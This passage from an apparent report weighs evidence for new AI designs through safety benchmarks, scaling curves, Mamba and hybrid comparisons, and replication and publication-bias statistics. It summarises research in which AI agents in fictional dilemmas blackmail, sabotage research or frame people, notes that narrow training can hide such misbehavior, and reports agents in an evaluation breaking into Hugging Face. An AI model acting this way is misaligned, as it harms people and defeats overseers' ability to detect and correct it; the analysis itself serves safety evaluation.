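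In the extreme case, a predictor that withheld every answer would satisfy the Scientist AI theorem perfectly. Bengio and colleagues recognize this and argue separately that their predictor would be accurate. LawZero's July 2026 announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, goes further and says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. To support that, LawZero would need to train predictors of several sizes and show that they match LLMs in accuracy while causing less harm.

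Some safety tests have the opposite bias and favor stronger systems. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute. A company could therefore train a bigger model in the usual way, score higher on a safety benchmark, and present the gain in capability as progress on safety.

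A correlation of 0.9, for instance, would mean that differences in capability account for 81 percent of the variation in safety scores (0.9² = 0.81). Researchers can adjust for this by fitting a line:

expected safety score = *a* + *b* × capability

If the line predicts a score of 80 for a model and the model gets 82, only 2 points could be due to its new design. This adjustment is less reliable for a world-model planner, because a line fitted to LLMs may not describe a very different kind of system. A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models state fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, but that benefit comes from capability, which a developer could also get from an LLM.

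Researchers could test the Scientist AI as a guardrail against an LLM monitor before anyone builds an agent from it. They could give both the same list of proposed actions, some of them harmful, and set both to block the same share of harmless ones, so that neither could score better simply by blocking more. They could then count how many harmful actions each let through.

### Safety training that carries over

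LeCun's contrast between design and fine-tuning assumes that fine-tuning generalizes poorly. Anthropic has tested this on its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it did something harmful, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma:

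| Additional training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of harmful choices on the test, but did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly this way. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

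The advice examples generalized much better. In these, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. Training on this set, which was 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like dilemmas, produced equally good results on the dilemmas and the best overall result on the separate audit. These results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19 percent.

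Two other kinds of training also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused software tools to ordinary safety exercises also produced a small but significant improvement. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why background documents matter. It shows that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. The same examples of good behavior are compatible with more than one principle, so a model's good behavior on similar examples cannot show which one it has learned.

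These results come from one company's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful action. But the results weaken the argument that LLMs should be replaced because safety training never generalizes. The transcripts also count against LeCun's claim that LLM agents cannot imagine the effects of their actions. In one, the model listed five options and considered the likely consequences of several before choosing.

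Guardrails can be as narrow as training examples. A limit on arm speed near people will not stop a robot from handing a child a cup of boiling water. A claimant should therefore test a planner on hazards its engineers did not consider when they wrote the guardrails, and have someone else choose those hazards.

### Tests by people trying to break the system

Ordinary tests sample situations that happen to arise, so they can miss the failures that an attacker would look for. For example, small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers have published many defenses against such changes that appeared to work.

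*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading conference had recently accepted, and defeated six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all 13 of the defenses it examined, even though their inventors had tried to break them. An inventor's failure to break a defense is therefore weak evidence that the defense is strong. The result does not mean that every defense fails, because the 13 were chosen as instructive examples.

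Surviving attacks by skilled outsiders who know exactly how a defense works can be much stronger evidence than surviving its inventors' attacks. Suppose a strong defense survives its inventors' attacks 95 percent of the time and a weak one survives them 90 percent of the time. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If the outsiders would break 90 percent of weak defenses and only 10 percent of strong ones, surviving their attacks has a likelihood ratio of 9.

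Neither LeCun's nor Bengio's proposal has yet faced such a test. For a planner, attackers would look for situations where the world model predicts a safe outcome but the real one is harmful. For the Scientist AI, they would look for harmful actions that the guardrail approves. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to resist instructions hidden in documents, because it treats a document as something a person wrote and not as an order to obey. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that attackers might target the program that labels documents, and they leave the question to future work.

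### A safety case for a constrained planner

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long prepared them. LawZero calls its paper a formal safety case, but the paper covers one component and does not address a particular use, so a hospital or power company using the system would still have to write most of the argument.

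Suppose a hospital wants to use an objective-driven robot to carry supplies, and the claim is that the robot will injure someone on at most one trip in a million. The argument might have these steps:

| Step | Evidence needed | Does the architecture supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's sensors detect everyone nearby | Tests with wheelchairs, children and poor lighting | No |
| The world model predicts movements accurately | Tests on the plans the robot selects, including rare situations | No |
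| The guardrails cover every serious way to cause injury | Review by hospital staff and safety engineers | No |
| The task objective matches what the hospital wants | Trials with staff, including badly worded requests | No |
| The robot never carries out a plan that it predicts will break a guardrail | A proof or inspection of the planning program | Yes, if guardrails are strict limits |
| The robot can always do something safe when no plan is allowed | Tests of stopping, including in doorways and during emergencies | Only in part |

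The probability of an injury is at most the sum of the probabilities that each step fails. A proof about the planning program can reduce one of these probabilities to zero but leaves the others unchanged. If the sensors might miss someone on one trip in 10,000, this argument cannot support a claim of one injury per million trips, however good the planner is, without evidence that very few of those misses would lead to an injury. A mathematical proof that a system is safe depends in the same way on its world model and specification.

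The architecture makes some of the missing evidence easier to collect. The planner predicts what will happen before each action, so the hospital can record every prediction and compare it with the result. After 100,000 trips, engineers would know how often the world model was wrong, and in which corridors. An LLM agent may also output predictions, but nothing guarantees that its actions depend on them. Anyone who claims that objective-driven AI is safer could begin by publishing a record of predictions and results. The architecture would also let engineers correct a guardrail without affecting the rest of the system.

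## Results at larger scale and in real use

Inventors usually test a new design on small models because large ones cost too much. An advantage at that size may shrink, vanish or grow in a model trained with a million times as much compute. It shrinks if the design supplies something a larger model would learn anyway. For example, a built-in rule that nearby words matter most helps a model trained on little text, but a model trained on trillions of words can learn when the rule holds. An advantage may vanish because training becomes unstable in deeper networks. It grows if the design removes a bottleneck that matters more in large models.

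### Scaling curves

A scaling curve plots a model's error against the compute used to train it. For language models, it often follows a power law:

excess error = *a* × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is compute, *a* is the excess error at C = 1, and *b* determines how quickly the error falls. "Excess" means above the minimum that no model could avoid, since text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that a new method follows 1.0 × C^(−0.10) and an old one follows 1.5 × C^(−0.15), where C = 1 is a small experiment:

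| Compute | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Old method | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In the small experiment, the old method would need 15 times as much compute to match the new one, but at the largest size the new method would need 17 times as much to match the old one. The curves cross at about 3,300.

A team that could test only the first two sizes would see the new method ahead both times, but with its lead shrinking from 33 to 16 percent. The team could extend the curves to estimate where they cross, but a small change in an exponent can move that estimate a lot. If the old method's exponent were 0.14 instead of 0.15, the curves would cross at about 25,000. The optimizers that Wen and Hall tuned also lost most of their lead as models grew, and Guide Labs had to extend its curves for Steerling-8B far beyond the models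 it had measured.

### Modified transformers, 2021 to 2026

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published modifications of the transformer in one codebase, mostly at about 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were usually minor changes, made the model bigger or slower, or had originally been developed in that codebase. This last pattern suggests that some published gains depend on software details.

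Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed, which may have handicapped some modifications. They checked this by trying 25 configurations of one modification, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt, and neither matched the plain transformer.

A year later, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best one changed with scale. On a set of language tests, the Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, scored 66.2 to the plain transformer's 65.3 at under 100 million parameters, but 78.3 to 81.5 at 2 to 3 billion. The plain transformer's performance improved fastest with compute, although it was not the best at every size.

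*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct update to the 2021 result and supports it, with some qualifications. It compared 19 newer modifications with a standard transformer of 1.2 billion parameters, using the same data and settings. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce at least one false success about 62 percent of the time. After a strict correction for this, only two modifications were significantly better than the standard transformer, and one of them then failed in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters.

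However, seven modifications that had looked at least slightly better than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters also finished training at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. That is several times the variation between runs at the smaller size, so the strict correction may have hidden some real gains. But all seven comparisons share a single baseline run. The modification with the highest score at 1.2 billion was also only sixth of the seven at 3 billion, so a small experiment may be able to show whether a change helps without showing which change helps most.

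Zhao and colleagues also found that prediction error can hide a serious weakness. One modification, sigmoid attention, raised the error by only 2.4 percent but lowered the average score on 12 language tests by 16 points. On a scaling curve based on error alone, it would have looked nearly as good as the baseline.

Transformers are the best example of an advantage that grew with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared them with LSTMs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute levels gives a ratio of about 77. Later refinements to the transformer, by contrast, gave about the same gain at every size tested.

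A modest lead in small models can become a large one as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues detected this trend using models of under 30 million parameters, which many laboratories can afford to train. Evaluators can therefore ask anyone who predicts a growing advantage for the same kind of scaling curve.

### How Mamba works

Mamba, a design from 2023, was a direct competitor to the transformer. In a transformer, attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the model must store information about all of them. The memory this takes grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total computation for attention grows with the square of the length.

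Mamba is a state-space model, which replaces this growing store with a fixed-size summary called the state. It works like a reader who keeps one page of notes and revises it after every word, instead of rereading the book. For each token, a layer calculates

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

where *x* is the token's list of numbers, *h* is the state and *y* is the output. A determines how much of the old state to keep, B what to add to it, and C what to read out.

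Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C for every token, so they could not keep an important word and skip an unimportant one. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made these quantities depend on the current token. In the simplest case, the state is a single number and the update is

hₜ = (1 − *g*)hₜ₋₁ + *g*xₜ

where the layer calculates *g*, between 0 and 1, from the token. For a filler word, *g* can be close to 0, which leaves the state almost unchanged. For a name that matters later, it can be close to 1, which replaces the old content.

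Gu and Dao reported that Mamba needed no attention, generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and matched the quality of transformers twice its size. Their main example for the last claim was a 3-billion-parameter Mamba that beat a 7-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an existing family of transformers. They also plotted scaling curves that included newer transformer recipes, but only up to about 1 billion parameters.

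### The 8-billion-parameter comparison

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared designs at 8 billion parameters, using the same data and training settings for each. Mamba's inventors were among the co-authors, which makes the findings unfavorable to Mamba more credible. The table shows the results after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba-2 is a faster version of Mamba, and the hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 layers that process each token separately.

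| Model | Average on 12 tests | MMLU with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.2 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 54.7 | 48.7 |
| Hybrid | 55.8 | 53.6 |

Pure Mamba models have a weakness that the averages don't show. In one test, a model gets a list of names and phone numbers and has to give one person's number. The transformer was almost perfect on lists of up to about 4,000 tokens, the length used in its training. Both Mamba models began making mistakes beyond about 500 tokens, although their wrong answers usually had several correct digits.

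Mamba-2 failed at 500 tokens because it had not learned to store the phone numbers exactly. Any fixed-size summary must fail on a long enough list, but Mamba-2's state had ample room for a few dozen phone numbers. By a rough calculation from the published dimensions, it has about a million numbers per layer.

Longer training did not fix this weakness, but it nearly closed another gap. Mamba-2 was 17 points behind the transformer on MMLU after 1.1 trillion training tokens, but only 1.4 points behind after 3.5 trillion. Stopping at 1.1 trillion would have made the gap look permanent. Even the less trained model did about as well as the transformer when the questions came without answer choices, so it apparently had the knowledge but had trouble with the multiple-choice format.

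The four attention layers were enough for the hybrid to outscore the transformer on all 12 tests. After more training on long texts, one version looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer after a long text and about as fast after a short one.

### Hybrids in 2025 and 2026

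In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a larger comparison from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with Gated DeltaNet layers, which also have a fixed-size state, and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It needed 35 percent fewer tokens than the original transformer to reach the same prediction error and 49 percent fewer to reach the same MMLU score.

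The hybrid had slightly more parameters and a few different training settings, so the comparison was not perfectly matched. It also did slightly worse on some tests, including a set of programming problems. But these differences are small compared with a saving of a third to a half, which appeared in a much longer training run than most architecture comparisons include.

Merrill and colleagues chose Gated DeltaNet over Mamba because, in theory, their version can keep track of changing situations in ways that neither Mamba nor a transformer can. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models and found that the layers that work best alone are not always the best in a hybrid, and that recall improved with more full attention.

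Several developers have released large hybrids. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) mentions Falcon-H1, with 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that use Mamba-2 layers for most sequence processing and a few attention layers to pass information directly between any two tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. These investments are better evidence for the architecture than another favorable result on a small benchmark, because a developer that chose the wrong architecture would waste an expensive training run.

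In October, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5, a model of similar size. Because both models are hybrids, the figure does not show how much faster hybrids are than transformers.

By late 2026, the claims from 2023 had fared as follows:

| Claim in 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Memory does not grow with the length of the text | Holds for Mamba layers, but a hybrid's attention layers still need a growing store |
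| Text generation is much faster | Holds for long texts, with little difference for short ones |
| Mamba matches transformers twice its size | Not confirmed: with equal size and data, Mamba-2 led by 1.5 points on average and failed at exact lookup |
| Attention is unnecessary | Dropped in the large hybrids |

Research on pure state-space models continues, and *Mamba-3* (2026) reports strong results for a new version, alone and in hybrids. None of this is evidence that hybrids are more interpretable or safer, and they are still LLMs whose internal numbers have no labels.

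### The hardware lottery

Some proponents of new paradigms say their ideas look weak only because current chips and software suit older ones. Hooker (2020) named this argument in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications. Progress came after researchers began to use graphics chips designed for video games and animation. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

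Specialized chips may now put other ideas at a disadvantage. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which generates text differently from most LLMs.

The argument is plausible, but it can excuse any failure. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Slow training, for instance, is likely both for a good idea on the wrong chip and for a bad idea, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Other evidence is more useful:

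| Experiment | Result if hardware is the obstacle | Result if the idea does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Give both methods the same data and as much time as they need | The new method is at least as accurate | It is still less accurate |
| Compare scaling curves by number of operations, not hours | Its error falls at least as fast | Its error falls more slowly |
| Write better software or build a small test chip | The speed gap closes roughly as predicted | The gap closes, but the results are no better |

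KANs do badly on the first test, because they performed worse than MLPs on images even when speed was not counted. Mamba passed the third test. Making A, B and C depend on the token ruled out the fast method that earlier state-space models had used, so Gu and Dao wrote a new algorithm that makes better use of a graphics chip's fastest memory. The algorithm ran up to three times as fast as previous methods on existing chips.

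These tests can still miss a good idea. If an advantage appears only in large models, and slow hardware makes large models unaffordable, the small experiments will look discouraging. Neural networks might have failed all three tests in 1985. Someone who believes their idea is in that position should say what hardware it needs and how large a model must be before the advantage appears, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

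### Records from deployment

Mainstream systems have the most known failures, partly because so many people use them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in an August 2026 investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack. There are no known similar incidents involving a Scientist AI or an objective-driven planner, but nobody appears to have put one into use.

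The "rule of three" shows how little a short clean record can prove. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

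| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose an established system has caused 1,000 serious failures in a billion uses, a rate of one in a million. A new system that has completed 3,000 trials without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate 1,000 times as high. The hospital robot was supposed to injure someone on at most one trip in a million. To support that claim from the record alone, the hospital would need about 3 million trips without an injury, which would take 100 robots 600 days at 50 trips a day each.

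Running 1,000 trials without a failure barely helps to distinguish a system that fails once in a million uses from one that fails 100 times as often. The first would pass all 1,000 trials 99.9 percent of the time and the second 90.5 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

Even these figures are too optimistic if the trials are easier than real use. Developers tend to demonstrate a system on tasks it can handle, and criminals have little reason to attack it until it controls something valuable. The rule also assumes that someone would notice every failure, which is more likely when a robot hits a person than when a loan model wrongly rejects an applicant.

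A long list of incidents is hard to interpret because the total depends on how many people use a system and how carefully they report problems. A fair comparison needs the failure rate per use, measured on similar tasks with the same definition of failure. Developers of widely used systems could publish the number of uses, which outsiders usually can't count, and developers of new systems could publish every trial, including failed ones.

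## Surveys of research practice: replication, reporting bias and hype

Few developers and researchers publish their failed trials and experiments, so readers mostly see successes. Surveys of research practice estimate how often other people can reproduce published results. Replication studies count failures from any cause, including weak baselines and leakage. Readers can use the resulting base rates to judge roughly how much to trust a new claim before looking at its details.

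### Rerunning, reimplementing and confirming

People use "reproduce" for at least three activities. Rerunning means executing the authors' code on their data. A match shows that the reported numbers came from that code, but a bug that inflated the original score will inflate the new one too. Reimplementing means writing a new program from the paper's description. Success shows that the description is complete and makes it unlikely that the original result came from a bug. Confirming the conclusion means testing what the authors inferred from their numbers, for example with new data or an ablation.

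The Hierarchical Reasoning Model passed the first test, since ARC Prize ran it and got about the published score. It largely failed the third, because its brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little to that score. Releasing working code therefore makes a start-up's performance claim easy to check, but does much less to show that its new principle explains the performance.

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, call a result reproducible if the same data and code produce it again, and replicable if new data also produce it. Other researchers use the two words interchangeably. Replication with new data is much harder to automate than reproduction. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a set of 39 claims from the social and behavioral sciences, does not give AI agents the new data they need, because human replicators have to find their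 own data too.

### Replication rates for AI papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff reported on six years of attempts to implement published methods without looking at the authors' code. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of 22 highly cited papers, using the original code where they could find it. In *RECLAIM* (2026), Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce one central number from each of 100 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

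| Study | What the reproducers had | Papers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | The paper only | 255 | 63.5% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Code and data | 7 | 86%, at least in part |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Data | 15 | 33%, at least in part |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, best agent | Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, best agent | Code and data | 33 | 27% |
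| Salunkhe and colleagues, best agent | Data | 33 | 15% |

Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. The reproduction rate may be too high for AI papers in general, because many of the methods were well known and Raff could learn them from lecture notes. It may also be too low, because one person made every attempt and was not an expert in every topic. Raff never succeeded with a paper that needed a computing cluster, which suggests that outsiders may struggle to check claims about large models.

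Raff also contacted authors about 50 papers. Attempts to reproduce the results succeeded for 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but for only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help. If so, the replies did not cause all of the extra successes, but the lack of a reply still strongly predicted failure.

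Gundersen and colleagues' two rates are very uncertain because they come from so few papers. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be from 49 to 97 percent with code and from 15 to 58 percent without it. Many of their attempts also ended because they reached the 40-hour limit. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, so failing to reproduce a result in 40 hours is far from refuting it.

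The most widely applicable estimate depends on these small numbers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used an LLM to check 56,800 papers from five conferences for links to code, open data and other documentation. In 2024, 64 percent of the experimental papers had both code and open data, up from 11 percent in 2014, and another 27 percent had open data only. Applying Gundersen and colleagues' rates gives

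0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

as the share of papers that an outsider could reproduce, compared with 28 percent in 2014. If both rates were at the low end of their ranges, the result would be about 35 percent, and at the high end about 78. The improvement in sharing is well established. The 64 percent is a forecast of what would happen if people tried, and it assumes that rates for papers from 2012 to 2016 still apply.

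### AI agents as replicators

The agents' low success rates do not mean that most NeurIPS papers are wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each of four agents once per paper, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. Failed runs used only 29 percent of the available computing time on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, it ran the right experiment but missed the target. Without a human attempt for comparison, nobody can tell whether those misses were due to the agent, chance or the paper.

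The best agent failed on 59 percent of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model. If nearly all of those papers were sound, an agent's failure is weak evidence against a paper. Even if the agent always failed on unsound papers, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which lowers the odds that a paper is right by only about 40 percent. Human experts also find the work hard. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), machine-learning experts scored 41 percent on PaperBench, an earlier test of replication from scratch, and the best agent scored 27 percent.

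A reported success is more informative if someone has checked it. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the auditor, an LLM that inspected the logs, confirmed only 73 reproductions. One agent claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed 10. Runs averaged about $12 each, so anyone making a claim about a new paradigm can easily afford several independent attempts. They should publish the logs along with the verdicts.

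In a much larger effort in July and August 2026, Hugging Face invited the public to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another leading conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. Automatic judges found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 percent. They counted 266 papers, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced.

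The 23 percent figure could be inflated by false alarms. The participants examined about 16 claims per paper, so wrongly flagging just 1.6 percent of claims would be enough to flag 23 percent of papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers disproved some of the supposed falsifications. Many tests were also small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered early participants $20 each in computing credit, which pays for little training. But the agents also found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that calculated something different from the formula in its paper.

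### Variation between runs

Even a perfect rerun may give a different score. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and an LLM picks its words partly at random. If a single score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/k)

when researchers run each method *k* times and average the results. With σ = 1.5 points and one run each, that is 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck. With ten runs each, it is about 0.7.

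Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this variation on five tasks and found it about as large as typical published improvements. They then simulated comparisons in which researchers ran each method once and declared a winner if it led by a typical published margin. About 10 percent of methods that were no better won, as did about 25 percent of those that were clearly better. A win was therefore about 2.5 times as likely for a clearly better method as for one that was no better (0.25 / 0.10). When the winner was instead decided by how often the new method won across 50 pairs of runs, the rates were about 5 and 70 percent, which raises this likelihood ratio to 14 (0.70 / 0.05).

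The choice of training and test examples caused more variation than the random starting parameters. Reporting five runs on one fixed test set therefore leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

The same problem affects LLMs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models on mathematics competitions. One of these competitions, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random numbers, and moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. Several papers had reported gains from training one such model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When the team re-evaluated those gains, they fell within the original model's normal variation. Gains from training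 on worked solutions held up better.

Scores on larger tests vary less between runs, but still too much to support claims of small improvements. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted, and they warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

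### Publication bias

Random variation misleads readers more when researchers publish only their successes. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 new ideas, of which 200 raise accuracy by 1 point and 800 have no effect on it. Each laboratory measures the gain with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point, and publishes only if the measured gain exceeds 2 points.

| | Useful ideas | Useless ideas |
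|---|---|---|
| Tested | 200 | 800 |
| True gain | 1 point | 0 |
| Chance of a measured gain above 2 points | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Published | 32 | 18 |
| Average published gain | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |

Readers see 50 papers that all report success, but 18 of them describe useless ideas, even though nobody in this example cheated or made a mistake. The published gains are almost equal for the useless ideas and the rest, so readers can't use them to tell which are which. If other laboratories repeated all 50 experiments, the average gain would fall to about 0.6 points, and only about five ideas would exceed 2 points again.

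Psychologists have measured the effect of reporting bias. For a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

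When 96 percent of published results are positive, a positive result is weak evidence that a hypothesis is true. If half of the hypotheses were true and every published test of a true one succeeded, 92 percent of published tests of false ones must also have succeeded. A positive result would then be only 1.09 times as likely for a true hypothesis as for a false one. The comparison with registered reports somewhat exaggerates the bias, because many registered reports were replications of doubtful findings, and researchers may choose that format for riskier ideas.

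The exact percentages do not apply to AI, where most papers present a new method instead of testing a hypothesis, but AI researchers probably also favour positive results when they report their work. Pineau and colleagues describe this bias in machine learning, and a laboratory can try a hundred versions of a program far more easily than a psychologist can run a hundred studies. But other people soon try to use a popular AI method, so a useless one may lose its reputation faster than a false finding in psychology.

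Acceptance at a conference is only a partial safeguard. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. According to Pineau and colleagues, the groups disagreed about 57 percent of the accepted papers. Acceptance shows that some experts found a paper good, but other experts might well have rejected it.

### Promotional language

Exaggeration often starts in universities' own press releases. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, 2014). Forty percent gave more direct advice than the paper did, 33 percent made a stronger claim about causes, and 36 percent drew conclusions about people that went beyond the paper's animal research.

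When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of related news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. This correlation doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because a confusingly written paper could mislead both press officers and journalists. But the study found little sign that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, so universities had little coverage to lose by being accurate.

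All of this concerns health research in 2011. The problem may be worse for AI companies, since many announce a system in a blog post without an independently reviewed paper. Journalists can also add their own exaggeration, as The Next Web did when it reported on Un-0.

Promotional words have become more common in research papers too. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts between 1974 and 2014*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) searched the abstracts of medical papers for 25 positive words such as "novel" and "innovative". The share of abstracts containing these words rose from 2.0 to 17.5 percent over that period, while neutral words showed no similar rise.

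Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, faster than in papers from other fields. The gap between AI and other fields has widened faster since late 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available, but we cannot conclude from the timing alone that they caused it.

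Word counts cannot show whether a claim is false. Some of the counted categories, such as scale and rigor, overlap with ordinary technical vocabulary, and a method described as new may in fact be new. Since nearly everyone now uses these words, finding them in an abstract is very weak evidence of whether the result will hold up. Comparing the abstract with the paper's own tables, as Sumner and colleagues compared press releases with papers, is slower but much more useful.

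### Underclaiming

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that papers about language models also often make the opposite error and understate what the models can do. Some cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. Others rely on tests built from questions that a particular model got wrong. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and a researcher keeps only the five it missed, the model will score zero on the resulting test. Bowman also worried that people who believe AI systems barely work will not prepare for the harm that capable ones could do, and will stop trusting researchers when they learn otherwise.

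No survey appears to have measured how common underclaiming is, so there is no good basis for saying that hype is more common. Claims about new paradigms often combine hype with underclaiming. For example, Logical Intelligence's sudoku demonstration promoted Kona partly by underrating LLMs, as the results of newer models showed.

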